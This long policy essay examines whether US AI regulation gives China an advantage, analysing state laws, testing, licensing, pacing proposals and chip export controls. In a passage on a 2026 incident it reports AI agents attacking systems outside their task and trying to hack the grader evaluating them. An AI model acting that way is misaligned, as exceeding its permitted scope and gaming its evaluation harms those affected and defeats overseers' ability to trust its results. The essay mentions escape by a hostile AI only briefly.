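# Does regulating AI in the United States hand an advantage to China?

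## What the objection says and which rules it is aimed at

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that new rules would help China by slowing American developers but not Chinese ones. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made this argument in June 2025 to defend a provision then before Congress. It would have stopped states, for ten years, from enforcing any law limiting AI (Tuquero, PolitiFact, 2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted it out of the bill. Cruz told the Daily Caller News Foundation that any Republican who voted to remove it would be giving "a massive gift to communist China". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (The Dispatch, *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*).

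The gift objection holds that lawmakers should reject an American AI rule because it would help China overtake the United States. The objection is older than the current AI laws. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 analysis by Navigating AI Risks, found it in earlier fights over privacy law and over breaking up the big technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg, then running Facebook, told Congress that American firms needed room to innovate in areas like facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said much the same of AI: "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." By June 2026, opponents of AI rules were constantly citing competition with China, according to Sheehan (2026) in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*.

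### Some terms

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Legislators need a more precise definition, so the California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning.

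Some developers sell access to their models and keep the weights private, while others publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced in July 2026 that it would publish the weights of its Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) notes that American regulators cannot directly control such a release.

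Export controls are American limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. They bind American companies, so they are regulation too, but their purpose is to hold China back. Some people who want rules for American AI developers also want these controls tightened. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked for both in a September 2026 essay.

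### Four premises

The objection needs four things to be true of whatever rule is on the table:

1. The rule slows American developers.
2. The slowdown shrinks the American lead over China, or reverses it.
3. China will not slow down too.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who cast the only vote to keep the ban on state laws, told The Dispatch that China would have its foot on the accelerator while Americans were "putting a little bit of water in our gas tank". But *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, limits the problem to rules that slow American progress toward powerful systems, such as strong regulation of large training runs. The government could help developers report incidents, or clarify who is liable for harm, without slowing them down. Restrictions on publishing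 research and sharing weights would even slow foreign developers more than American ones.

How much a slowdown matters depends on its length relative to the American lead. David Sacks, a technology investor and President Trump's former AI "czar", said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. On that estimate, a week's delay would barely reduce the lead, while a year's delay would eliminate it. This arithmetic may not hold if Chinese progress depends on American progress, as an analysis described in *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) contends, because slowing the United States would then slow China as well.

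The argument that China will not slow down usually takes the form of a rhetorical question. Vice President JD Vance asked in May 2025 whether China would pause if America did, and imagined Americans "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". The Heritage Foundation's July 2026 commentary *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* instead asserted that Xi Jinping had "just ordered full-speed ahead". *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that neither leader seemed interested in a joint slowdown in September. If both countries slowed by the same amount, the gap between them would stay the same and neither would gain an advantage.

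Finally, the objection holds only if the harm of a Chinese lead outweighs whatever the rule would have prevented. Cruz says that if America loses, China will hold "the dominant economic position for the next generation". Plenty of people who want AI slowed down agree that a Chinese lead would be bad. Amodei called it a "grave danger" in the same essay that argued for slowing, as The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports. Someone who thinks that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone may accept the rest of the objection and still want the rule. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which rejects the objection, concedes that the more important one expects AI to be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first.

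The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. For the premise about speed, if the American lead is *L* months, the rule delays American developers by *d* months, and Chinese developers slow by *c* months over the same period, the lead afterwards is *L* − *d* + *c*. With a six-month lead, a one-month delay and no Chinese slowdown, five months remain. The objector then has to show that losing that month does more damage than the rule prevents.

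A rule can cause a fixed delay or one that grows. If a rule holds back every finished model for thirty days, releases run a month late but fall no further behind, provided the developer keeps training the next model in the meantime. A rule that makes development a tenth slower adds a little over a month of delay in the first year, about as much again in the second, and so on for as long as it lasts. Politicians have used the gift objection against both kinds of rule, and against rules that would delay almost nothing.

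### What the rules demand

The lightest rules require disclosure. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) reports that California, Illinois and New York have passed laws that make top developers reveal how they test for catastrophic risks. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and managing such risks. Every frontier developer must publish a short report by the time it releases a new model, and must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also extends protections for whistleblowers, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of this but shortens the 15-day reporting window to 72 hours. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls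 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists no whistleblower protection among the New York requirements. Illinois also requires a yearly independent third-party audit, according to the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*.

These laws take staff time to comply with but should rarely delay a model, since the report can come out on release day and California accepts the technical documentation that developers already publish if it contains the required information. The closest thing to an approval requirement is in New York, where large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts before developing or deploying a frontier model in the state, but they don't have to wait for a decision on the model. Yet two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, Cruz and two senior Trump administration officials warned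 that the state's AI rules could weaken America in the race with China, according to the law firm Akin's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025).

Other rules govern the use of AI. Colorado's 2024 act covered systems that help decide who gets jobs, health care, education or housing (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Developers and the businesses using their systems would have owed a duty of reasonable care, and the act called for annual impact assessments (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Cruz said the act "turns AI into the left's DEI police". It never took effect, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law on transparency, record-keeping and consumer rights, which starts on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A rule of this kind may delay a bank or hospital in adopting a system, but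 it would not require developers to delay training the next frontier model.

Much of the case against the state laws concerned their number more than their content. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, said that a "patchwork" of them would strangle innovation and crush start-ups, in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Tillis complained that China does not regulate province by province. Sacks wants "one rulebook". This is an argument for preemption, a federal law that overrides state ones. It is not an argument against a single federal disclosure rule, even one that required everything California requires now.

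Testing before release affects the models more directly. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which the government tests powerful new models thirty days before the public gets them. An earlier version had said ninety days, and Sheehan recounts that Trump called off its signing because he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead". The programme can delay a release by no more than the length of the test, and a company in a hurry can decline to take part. Only the release is delayed, so the developer could still use the new model internally during testing.

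Under licensing, a model has to pass a test before the government allows its release. Sacks calls this "an FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve a new medicine before anyone can sell it. With such an agency, Sacks told Fox Business, "we could lose this AI race to China". In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a step in this direction that would give the government standing authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. The delay from a licence has no built-in limit, because it lasts until the regulator approves the model. The objection is therefore much stronger against licensing than against disclosure, particularly if the regulator is slow or understaffed.

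Limits on the pace of AI development are intended to delay it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (quoted in mtslive, *Pacing the Frontier*). Amodei's September proposal starts with independent evaluators inside the companies, followed by regulation, coordination among democracies, and finally agreements with China (Carr, 2026, *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*). Supporters of pacing can hardly deny that it slows American developers, so they have to dispute the objection's other premises. Amodei's plan does this with chip limits meant to protect the lead over China during the slowdown and agreements meant to make China slow down as well.

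The moratorium on building data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025 would slow AI development indirectly, by limiting the supply of compute. Sacks cited the proposal at Davos the following month as part of an overregulatory "fit of pessimism", according to Fortune (2026).

*Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Sanders has also proposed a full pause on AI development until Congress can set up an oversight agency. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied to such ideas that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China. That is a serious argument against a pause in the United States alone, since every month of pause takes a month off the lead unless Chinese developers stall without American advances to learn from. But Sanders has argued for Trump and Xi to agree on an international pause, as even The Daily Wire's hostile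 *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* makes clear. The question then is whether China would sign such an agreement and keep to it.

### What there is to win

In September 2026, Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat to an American win, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says*. The slogan doesn't define winning, and people who describe AI as a race have at least three different goals in mind. A rule that puts one of those goals at risk may not affect the others.

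One prize is having the best model. Sacks had this in mind when he wrote "This is how you lose the AI race" after Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for coding web pages. A few months' lead in model quality would be worth most if AI became able to improve itself, because a small head start could then quickly grow into a large one. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes this scenario, though its author doubted it at the time. Without a feedback loop like this, it is less clear why a lead of five months instead of six would be decisive. Licensing and limits on the pace of development are the rules that bear most directly on this prize.

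Another way to win is to have the most widely used AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, measures success by market share, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. Cruz's remark at the same conference, that the winner's values "will dominate AI", also seems to depend on whose systems people use. A country that leads in research can still lose by this measure if its businesses adopt AI slowly, or if the rest of the world prefers a cheaper open-weight model from somewhere else. Navigating AI Risks treats the spread of AI through an economy as a source of power that depends on having enough engineers to put new systems to work. A rule like Colorado's affects how widely AI is used more than it affects the quality of the best model.

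The objection is also about military advantage. "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots," Cruz said in 2026. Rules on hiring software or mortgage decisions have almost no effect on military advantage. SB 53 has little effect either, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. A licensing requirement or a pause could have a large effect if the armed forces rely on the same frontier models as everyone else and the rule doesn't exempt them.

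These aims can conflict, as they do over chip sales. Someone who cares about market share has a reason to let the American chip companies Nvidia and AMD sell to China, while someone who cares about having the best model, or about weapons, has a reason to stop them, because Chinese developers need the chips for compute. Amodei told the Axios conference that selling them was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but still wanted American technology to spread abroad.

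## The case that regulation helps China

In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, told a technology conference in Washington that China was perhaps three to six months behind the United States, and that too much regulation could damage American innovation. "It's a very close race," he said (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). A year later he put the lead at six to nine months and warned on Fox Business that overregulation could lose it. Two spoken estimates can't establish a trend, but by his figures the lead grew during the year in which California passed SB 53.

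Sacks wants some rules. In March 2026 he hoped Congress would pass a single national framework with Democratic votes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). He mainly objects to making developers ask permission before they release anything. "Permissionless innovation is how America won the internet," he wrote in July, adding that the country could still address risks "in a targeted way".

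### Kimi K3

That post responded to Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released the day before, on 16 July 2026. Axios reported that it beat the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of coding web pages, at roughly 40% lower cost. It came third on a broader index of model ability, according to TNW's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose"*. Sacks called the release "concerning" and blamed American policy: bans on new data centres, layers of state regulation and the push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves ...".

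Much of what Sacks blamed had not happened yet. Anthropic had proposed only five weeks earlier that the government be able to block releases, and a proposal cannot have slowed models already on sale. Congress had not passed Bernie Sanders's moratorium on data centres, and Maine's governor had vetoed an 18-month freeze on large ones. At least 54 towns and counties did have moratoriums by May, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). But a shortage of American data centres is unlikely to explain K3. The AI critic Gary Marcus answered Sacks with a Goldman Sachs chart that put American cloud companies' capital spending in 2027 at about eight times China's.

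K3 is better evidence that the race is close than that regulation made it close. The investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Sacks but added that American immigration policy was "scaring away brilliant talent". McGuire, a speaker in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed to distillation. A company can train its model on a rival model's answers to hundreds of thousands of questions, which avoids much of the cost of training. McGuire said K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's model when users ask.

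Sacks also turned the argument on the companies' own safeguards. "Woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness," he posted that weekend, and he criticised Anthropic for making the country less competitive, as Fortune (2026) reported. The charge now covered restraint that no law required. Yet in September he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) discusses in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. That question fits poorly with his argument, because if every month counts, a month that a company gives up voluntarily sets America back as much as one that a regulator takes. It works better as an accusation of bad faith, since Sacks suspects the large developers of wanting rules that would hold back their competitors. The developers answer that a company slowing down alone would lose its place to the next one. Axios' *Labs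 are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who increasingly see a race they can't safely slow on their own.

### A short lead

A ninety-day hold on each new model would use up a third to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead, while a thirty-day hold would use up a ninth to a sixth. This explains why Sacks welcomed Trump's June order on voluntary testing once the review period had fallen from ninety days to thirty. He called the change a "game changer" because it let developers comply without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Even someone who firmly believes that regulation is a gift to China can therefore accept government testing that fits into the time a developer needs anyway.

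Delays to American AI development would matter more if AI starts to speed up its own development. Suppose the best American models double in capability every year on some measure, and Chinese models follow the same curve six months behind. The American models are then about 1.4 times as capable. If AI systems take over the research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes the American models 64 times as capable, and a one-month American delay cuts that to 32. A delay that hardly matters today could then be decisive, particularly if the stronger models also helped with weapons or cyberattacks.

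Dario Amodei, who expects this kind of acceleration, has proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally. The limit would slow developers when a delay would set them back most. Amodei and his opponents can agree on how fast things would move in such a period and still disagree about what to fear, because people would also find it hardest then to check what the systems were doing. The doubling example also assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader's latest model, which distillation makes doubtful.

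### Fifty rulebooks

Axios reported that Ted Cruz argued at a conference in September 2025 that beating China had to come before efforts to regulate AI. His campaign against state laws rests on a more specific complaint, which Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had made to a House subcommittee that spring. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, Thierer said American developers risked being squeezed between European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state and local mandates. Legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in under five months. He asked the members to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage whose idea for an application is obstructed by hundreds of differing definitions and requirements.

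Thierer's colleagues worry most about the largest states. A company that sells across the country will often build one product to satisfy the strictest big market, so California's rules can end up shaping what is sold in Texas. R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* counted more than 240 pending bills in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois alone. It also cited a survey of state proposals that found 57 definitions of "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision system".

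Thierer backed the proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, calling it a "learning period". His precedents were a 1998 law that kept states from imposing discriminatory taxes on online commerce and a 2004 law that limited regulation of commercial human spaceflight while the industry was young. He argued that laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products would still apply to AI during that period. He could also cite Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, who said that the Colorado AI act he signed would "create a complex compliance regime" and later endorsed a federal moratorium.

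Most of those thousand bills never became law. By July 2025 the states had passed dozens, according to The Dispatch. The dorm-room founder is also a poor example of who the frontier laws burden, since California exempts small developers from its requirement to publish a safety framework. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is more convincing when applied to rules on using AI. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told The Dispatch that fifty sets of laws would make it harder for "AI adopters to use AI" and leave them less competitive.

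Thom Tillis fairly points out that China isn't regulating province by province, but having a single set of rules doesn't show how burdensome those rules are. American state laws also constrain Chinese firms that do business in those states, unless nobody can enforce the laws against them, as with a model that anyone can download.

### Rules that grow

Some opponents worry mainly that today's rules will grow into stricter ones. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested an approval regime for frontier models like the one for medicines. *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump’s Meeting With Xi* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-innovation group, who wrote, "China must be cheering." When Trump signed the voluntary testing order a month later, Sacks responded to fears that it "could morph into an 'FDA for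 AI'". He said the order expressly forbids a new licensing requirement, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) from NewsBusters, a conservative media-watch site. A later president could still sign a different order.

The fear that regulation helps China has a real basis in regulators' incentives. An official who approves a model that then helps someone attack a power grid will take the blame, but one who delays a useful model for three months will rarely hear about it, because the people it would have helped don't know they were affected. So the official has a reason to ask for one more test, and each new accident gives the agency grounds to ask for more staff and wider powers.

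The burden would also fall more heavily on smaller developers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Those smaller American developers are best placed to offer an alternative to Chinese open-weight models. If certification drove them out, America could keep its lead in the most advanced models but lose the cheaper end of the market to companies like Moonshot.

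Sacks has called Amodei's plans a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Recent AI rules have shrunk as well as grown. Trump's review period fell by two thirds, and Colorado replaced its act with a narrower one. But both cuts came before the rules began to operate, so neither shows what happens once an agency exists.

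### Building on Chinese models

A company that trains a model further on its own data and builds its software around it has a reason to stay with the model's developer for the next version. If American models arrive late, foreign customers may already have settled on Chinese ones. According to Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's AI standards and gain economically and militarily. In June 2026 Sacks warned that restricting access to the most advanced American models could undercut this strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Some of Trump's other technology allies thought the security risks justified limits.

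Open weights make this kind of influence easy to gain. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, says in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that wide adoption can extend Moonshot's influence even when the company lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. This has already happened in America, where the legal-technology company Harvey announced in August a model called Tenet, built on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Sacks defended the choice as American innovation on top of open systems, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won’t Stop China* (2026).

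Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private, so Harvey could not have downloaded them however early they came out. Price and control over the model seem to matter more to customers like Harvey than a month's difference in release date. The adoption argument is therefore strongest against rules that would stop American developers from publishing strong open-weight models, and weak against a short test of a closed model.

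### Why someone worried about AI might agree

Someone who fears AI might still oppose American rules because they think a Chinese developer in the lead would take less care. Michael Rosen, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) that Beijing was racing ahead "without any of the safeguards that democratic governance provides". If so, an American law would slow the safer developers and leave the most dangerous project untouched.

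Even an AI that reliably does what its owner wants is dangerous when the owner is a police state. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a user, apparently connected with China's public security system, who asked ChatGPT to design a system that would scrape "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them and send out risk alerts. Chinese government entities had earlier asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of people they categorised as Uyghur-related.

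A rule that makes American AI developers safer can still raise the total risk of catastrophe if it makes a Chinese lead more likely. Call the chance that China takes the lead *q*, the chance of catastrophe under an American lead *a*, and the chance under a Chinese lead *c*. The total risk is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qc*. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 10%, *c* is 20% and *q* is 20%, which gives a total of 12%. If a rule cuts *a* to 8% but raises *q* to 40%, the total rises to 12.8%. If it raises *q* only to 25%, the total falls to 11%. With these numbers, the rule lowers the total risk only if *q* stays below one in three.

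A rule that barely slows anyone easily passes this test, but a long unilateral pause may well fail it. The result also depends on *c*, which can't be inferred from the nature of the Chinese government alone, because the Chinese Communist Party, which censors its chatbots, has its own reasons to fear an AI it can't control.

Someone with these worries might also want to save the lead for when models become really dangerous. A developer that is nine months ahead at that point can stop for six months to study its models and still be in front. It can't do that if rules on today's weaker models have already slowed it by six months. This argument is about when to slow down, and it would support strict rules at that later point.

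### The accusation that Beijing encourages restraint

Some opponents of regulation go further and say that China is promoting American restraint. They were responding to a panel on the existential risks of AI that Sanders held at the Capitol on 29 April 2026, a month after he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre moratorium. Max Tegmark and David Krueger, researchers from North American universities, took part. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Xue called the idea of a US-China AI race "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for cooperation on safety.

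Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Senator Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called him a threat to national security, though Particle News notes there was no public finding of an intelligence breach. Rosen wrote that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centres through Sanders.

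The Bitcoin Policy Institute report of May 2026 makes the charge most fully. Sam Lyman, who wrote it, used to be Bessent's chief speechwriter. Some of the facts Lyman cites are on the public record. Xue is a counsellor to China's State Council, its cabinet, and chairs an official expert committee on AI governance. Chinese state outlets have published stories under their own names that blame American data centres for rising electricity bills. Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American living in Shanghai, has funded left-wing American groups that oppose data centres and chip export controls and often echo Chinese government positions.

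OpenAI added evidence of covert activity in June. It banned a group of accounts whose operators posed as Americans and posted that data centres were raising household bills. A private Chinese company that works for provincial governments probably ran the accounts. A second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a standard scale for influence operations, and found that most posts drew little or no engagement. Its finding of negligible impact is more credible because OpenAI needs data centres, so the finding runs against its own interest.

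The claim that a Chinese campaign is behind the moratorium is an inference from these facts. Lyman leaves open whether the groups coordinate, and says that is a question for law enforcement and the intelligence agencies. He finds it suspicious that Sanders's bill came 107 days after more than 230 organisations signed a letter demanding a moratorium, but groups that want a law commonly write to Congress, and members sometimes respond by introducing a bill. Much of the foreign money in the report comes from a Swiss billionaire and a British one, so it is little evidence of Chinese involvement.

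Graphika, a company that analyses social media, has tracked opposition to data centres for a year. Its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED, in *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, that Americans were leading the online conversation. Graphika had not seen organised or large-scale foreign campaigns, apart from a network of AI-generated avatars that sporadically mentioned American technology companies and some Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may exist just to make money. In a poll that WIRED cites, more than half of Americans supported a moratorium on data centres. The China scholar Samm Sacks thought that state media were probably exploiting existing complaints instead of planting them, according to the news site Domino Theory. The site also reports that a group linked to executives at OpenAI and Palantir pays influencers to promote AI and stoke fears about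 China.

Republicans have nonetheless asked for federal investigations. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, recommends sanctions on the Chinese contractors involved. Sanctions would be a reasonable response to covert accounts, but they would not show that Beijing is behind proposals to test or license frontier models, since the posts OpenAI describes concern electricity prices, tariffs and OpenAI's own reputation.

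Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Within days of the panel, the White House was considering official talks with Beijing on AI risks. Mitchell reported that Bessent would lead the American side.

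## The case that the United States can regulate and stay ahead

People who think a Chinese lead would be dangerous can still support AI rules. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2025 that the safety laws then being discussed would add too little expense to erase America's lead and might even lengthen it. Dario Amodei concedes that safety measures can use up some of the lead, and wants America to build a longer one so that it can take those measures and stay ahead.

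Alexander defends only a few rules, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which he expects to add 1 or 2% to the cost of training a model. He thinks Colorado's 2024 act could have done real damage, because it would have burdened the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI, and he expects China to compete mainly on how widely it uses AI. He also allows that regulation could hand China an advantage later, if much stricter safety rules arrive around the time China solves its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s.

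### How a safety rule might help

Alexander's first reason is that securing a data centre against escape by a hostile AI also makes it harder for Chinese spies to break in. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and Alexander called it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity rule.

A security rule could have a large benefit, because a thief who copies the weights of the best American model wipes out the lead in model quality at once. Suppose the lead is six months, the chance of such a theft in a given year is 20%, and the rule halves that chance. The rule then saves an average of 0.6 months of lead, or about 18 days. That would justify delaying American developers by a week, but not by a month.

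SB 53 may not achieve anything like that, because it requires developers to describe their security but sets no standard for it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for binding standards, with regular test attacks to find weaknesses. Even those would do nothing about distillation, which requires only a model's answers.

The second reason is that tags on advanced chips would help to catch smugglers. The tags would let governments track where the chips are and how people use them, and people who worry about AI want this partly so that countries could monitor a future international pause. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Alexander puts the budget of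 the agency that is supposed to stop the smuggling at about $50 million a year.

Tags would do less about Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries, because the chips are where their owner said they would be. A tag would also have to record who was using the chip. A tracking law would bind the companies that make and sell chips, so Congress could pass one without regulating AI developers, and it might well find the votes. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted the door to China "slammed shut", and that its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk.

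Alexander's third reason, the most speculative of the four, is that visible American caution might strengthen the position of cautious people in China's own debate about safety and speed. A signal of restraint is convincing only if it requires some sacrifice, and Alexander defends these rules on the ground that they require almost none. A Chinese official who sees an American company publish a safety framework has little reason to conclude that America is holding back. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, wants the United States to pause AI research, partly to show Beijing that it is serious (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A pause would be a much stronger signal, but it would also put the American lead at risk.

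Finally, Alexander argues that light rules now could prevent harsh ones later. Governments overreact to catastrophes, and he thinks that even a minor AI accident, such as malware that brought down a few websites, could do to the AI industry what the attacks of 11 September 2001 did to aviation. If light rules halved the chance of an early catastrophe, they would be well worth a 1% increase in training costs. But the halving is his assumption, and disclosure laws may reduce the risk by much less.

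An accident in 2026 partly tested this prediction. In what Amodei (2026) calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that was evaluating them. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. California's SB 53, passed the year before, didn't prevent it. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development. So a small accident did increase the pressure for stricter rules, although the pressure came from the head of a rival company and not from a panicked Congress.

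### Selling chips to China

Alexander also doubts that some opponents of safety rules care about the race as much as they claim. He says several of the loudest also support selling Nvidia's chips to China. His main example is David Sacks, who he says worked from inside the White House to dismantle export controls and anti-smuggling efforts. Alexander cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that one proposed change to the export rules would have cut America's compute advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. A 1 or 2% rise in training costs is trivial by comparison. Chips sold to China are also unavailable to American developers.

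Supporters reply that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. In their view, Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and help its chips improve. Alexander answers that China has wanted industrial self-sufficiency for decades, and that its government can keep paying for the development of Chinese chips while its AI companies import better ones.

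Amodei gave a different answer in February 2025, when he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years but that he expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030 at the latest. On that schedule, it hardly matters who controls the Chinese chip market in 2038. This argument should persuade Sacks, who says that "every month counts". But someone whose aim is market share can consistently oppose both export controls and AI rules, because both can make it harder for American companies to sell to their customers.

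Some people defend chip sales to China by saying that a shortage of chips makes Chinese engineers more efficient. Alexander replies that, by the same reasoning, America should make its safety rules a hundred times stricter, since a chip shortage would make American developers more efficient too. Others fear that a very long American lead would frighten China into a crash AI programme. Alexander replies that people who want a short lead can't also object to safety rules because they shorten it.

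An inconsistent person can still be right about safety rules, though. And the charge of inconsistency doesn't apply to anyone who opposes both the rules and the chip sales.

### A lead to spend on safety

Amodei took the objection that regulation is a gift to China more seriously than Alexander does. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said the argument that China would "just jump ahead and beat us" if the United States passed safety laws was "absolutely correct". He thought that if the two countries were level, neither would have a reason to slow down, and Americans would have to fear both an unsafe Chinese system and Chinese domination.

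Amodei argued that a longer lead would give America time to make its AI systems safe. If it were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months on safety and still be eighteen months in front. He favoured lengthening the lead by holding China back with export controls, because speeding up American development would leave less time for care.

He wanted to try cooperation with China but didn't expect much from it, guessing that treaties might make things 10% safer. No authority can bind both countries the way one law can bind every American developer. He told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task" was to find evidence of danger strong enough to persuade both governments.

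Anthropic kept pressing for chip controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee that December, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper arguing that democracies had a substantial lead in compute. Chinese models were still close behind American ones, which the company blamed partly on smuggled chips and Chinese use of American compute through foreign data centres, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

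That explanation is plausible, but a small gap between the models could also mean that chip controls matter less than Anthropic thinks. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accused the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence".

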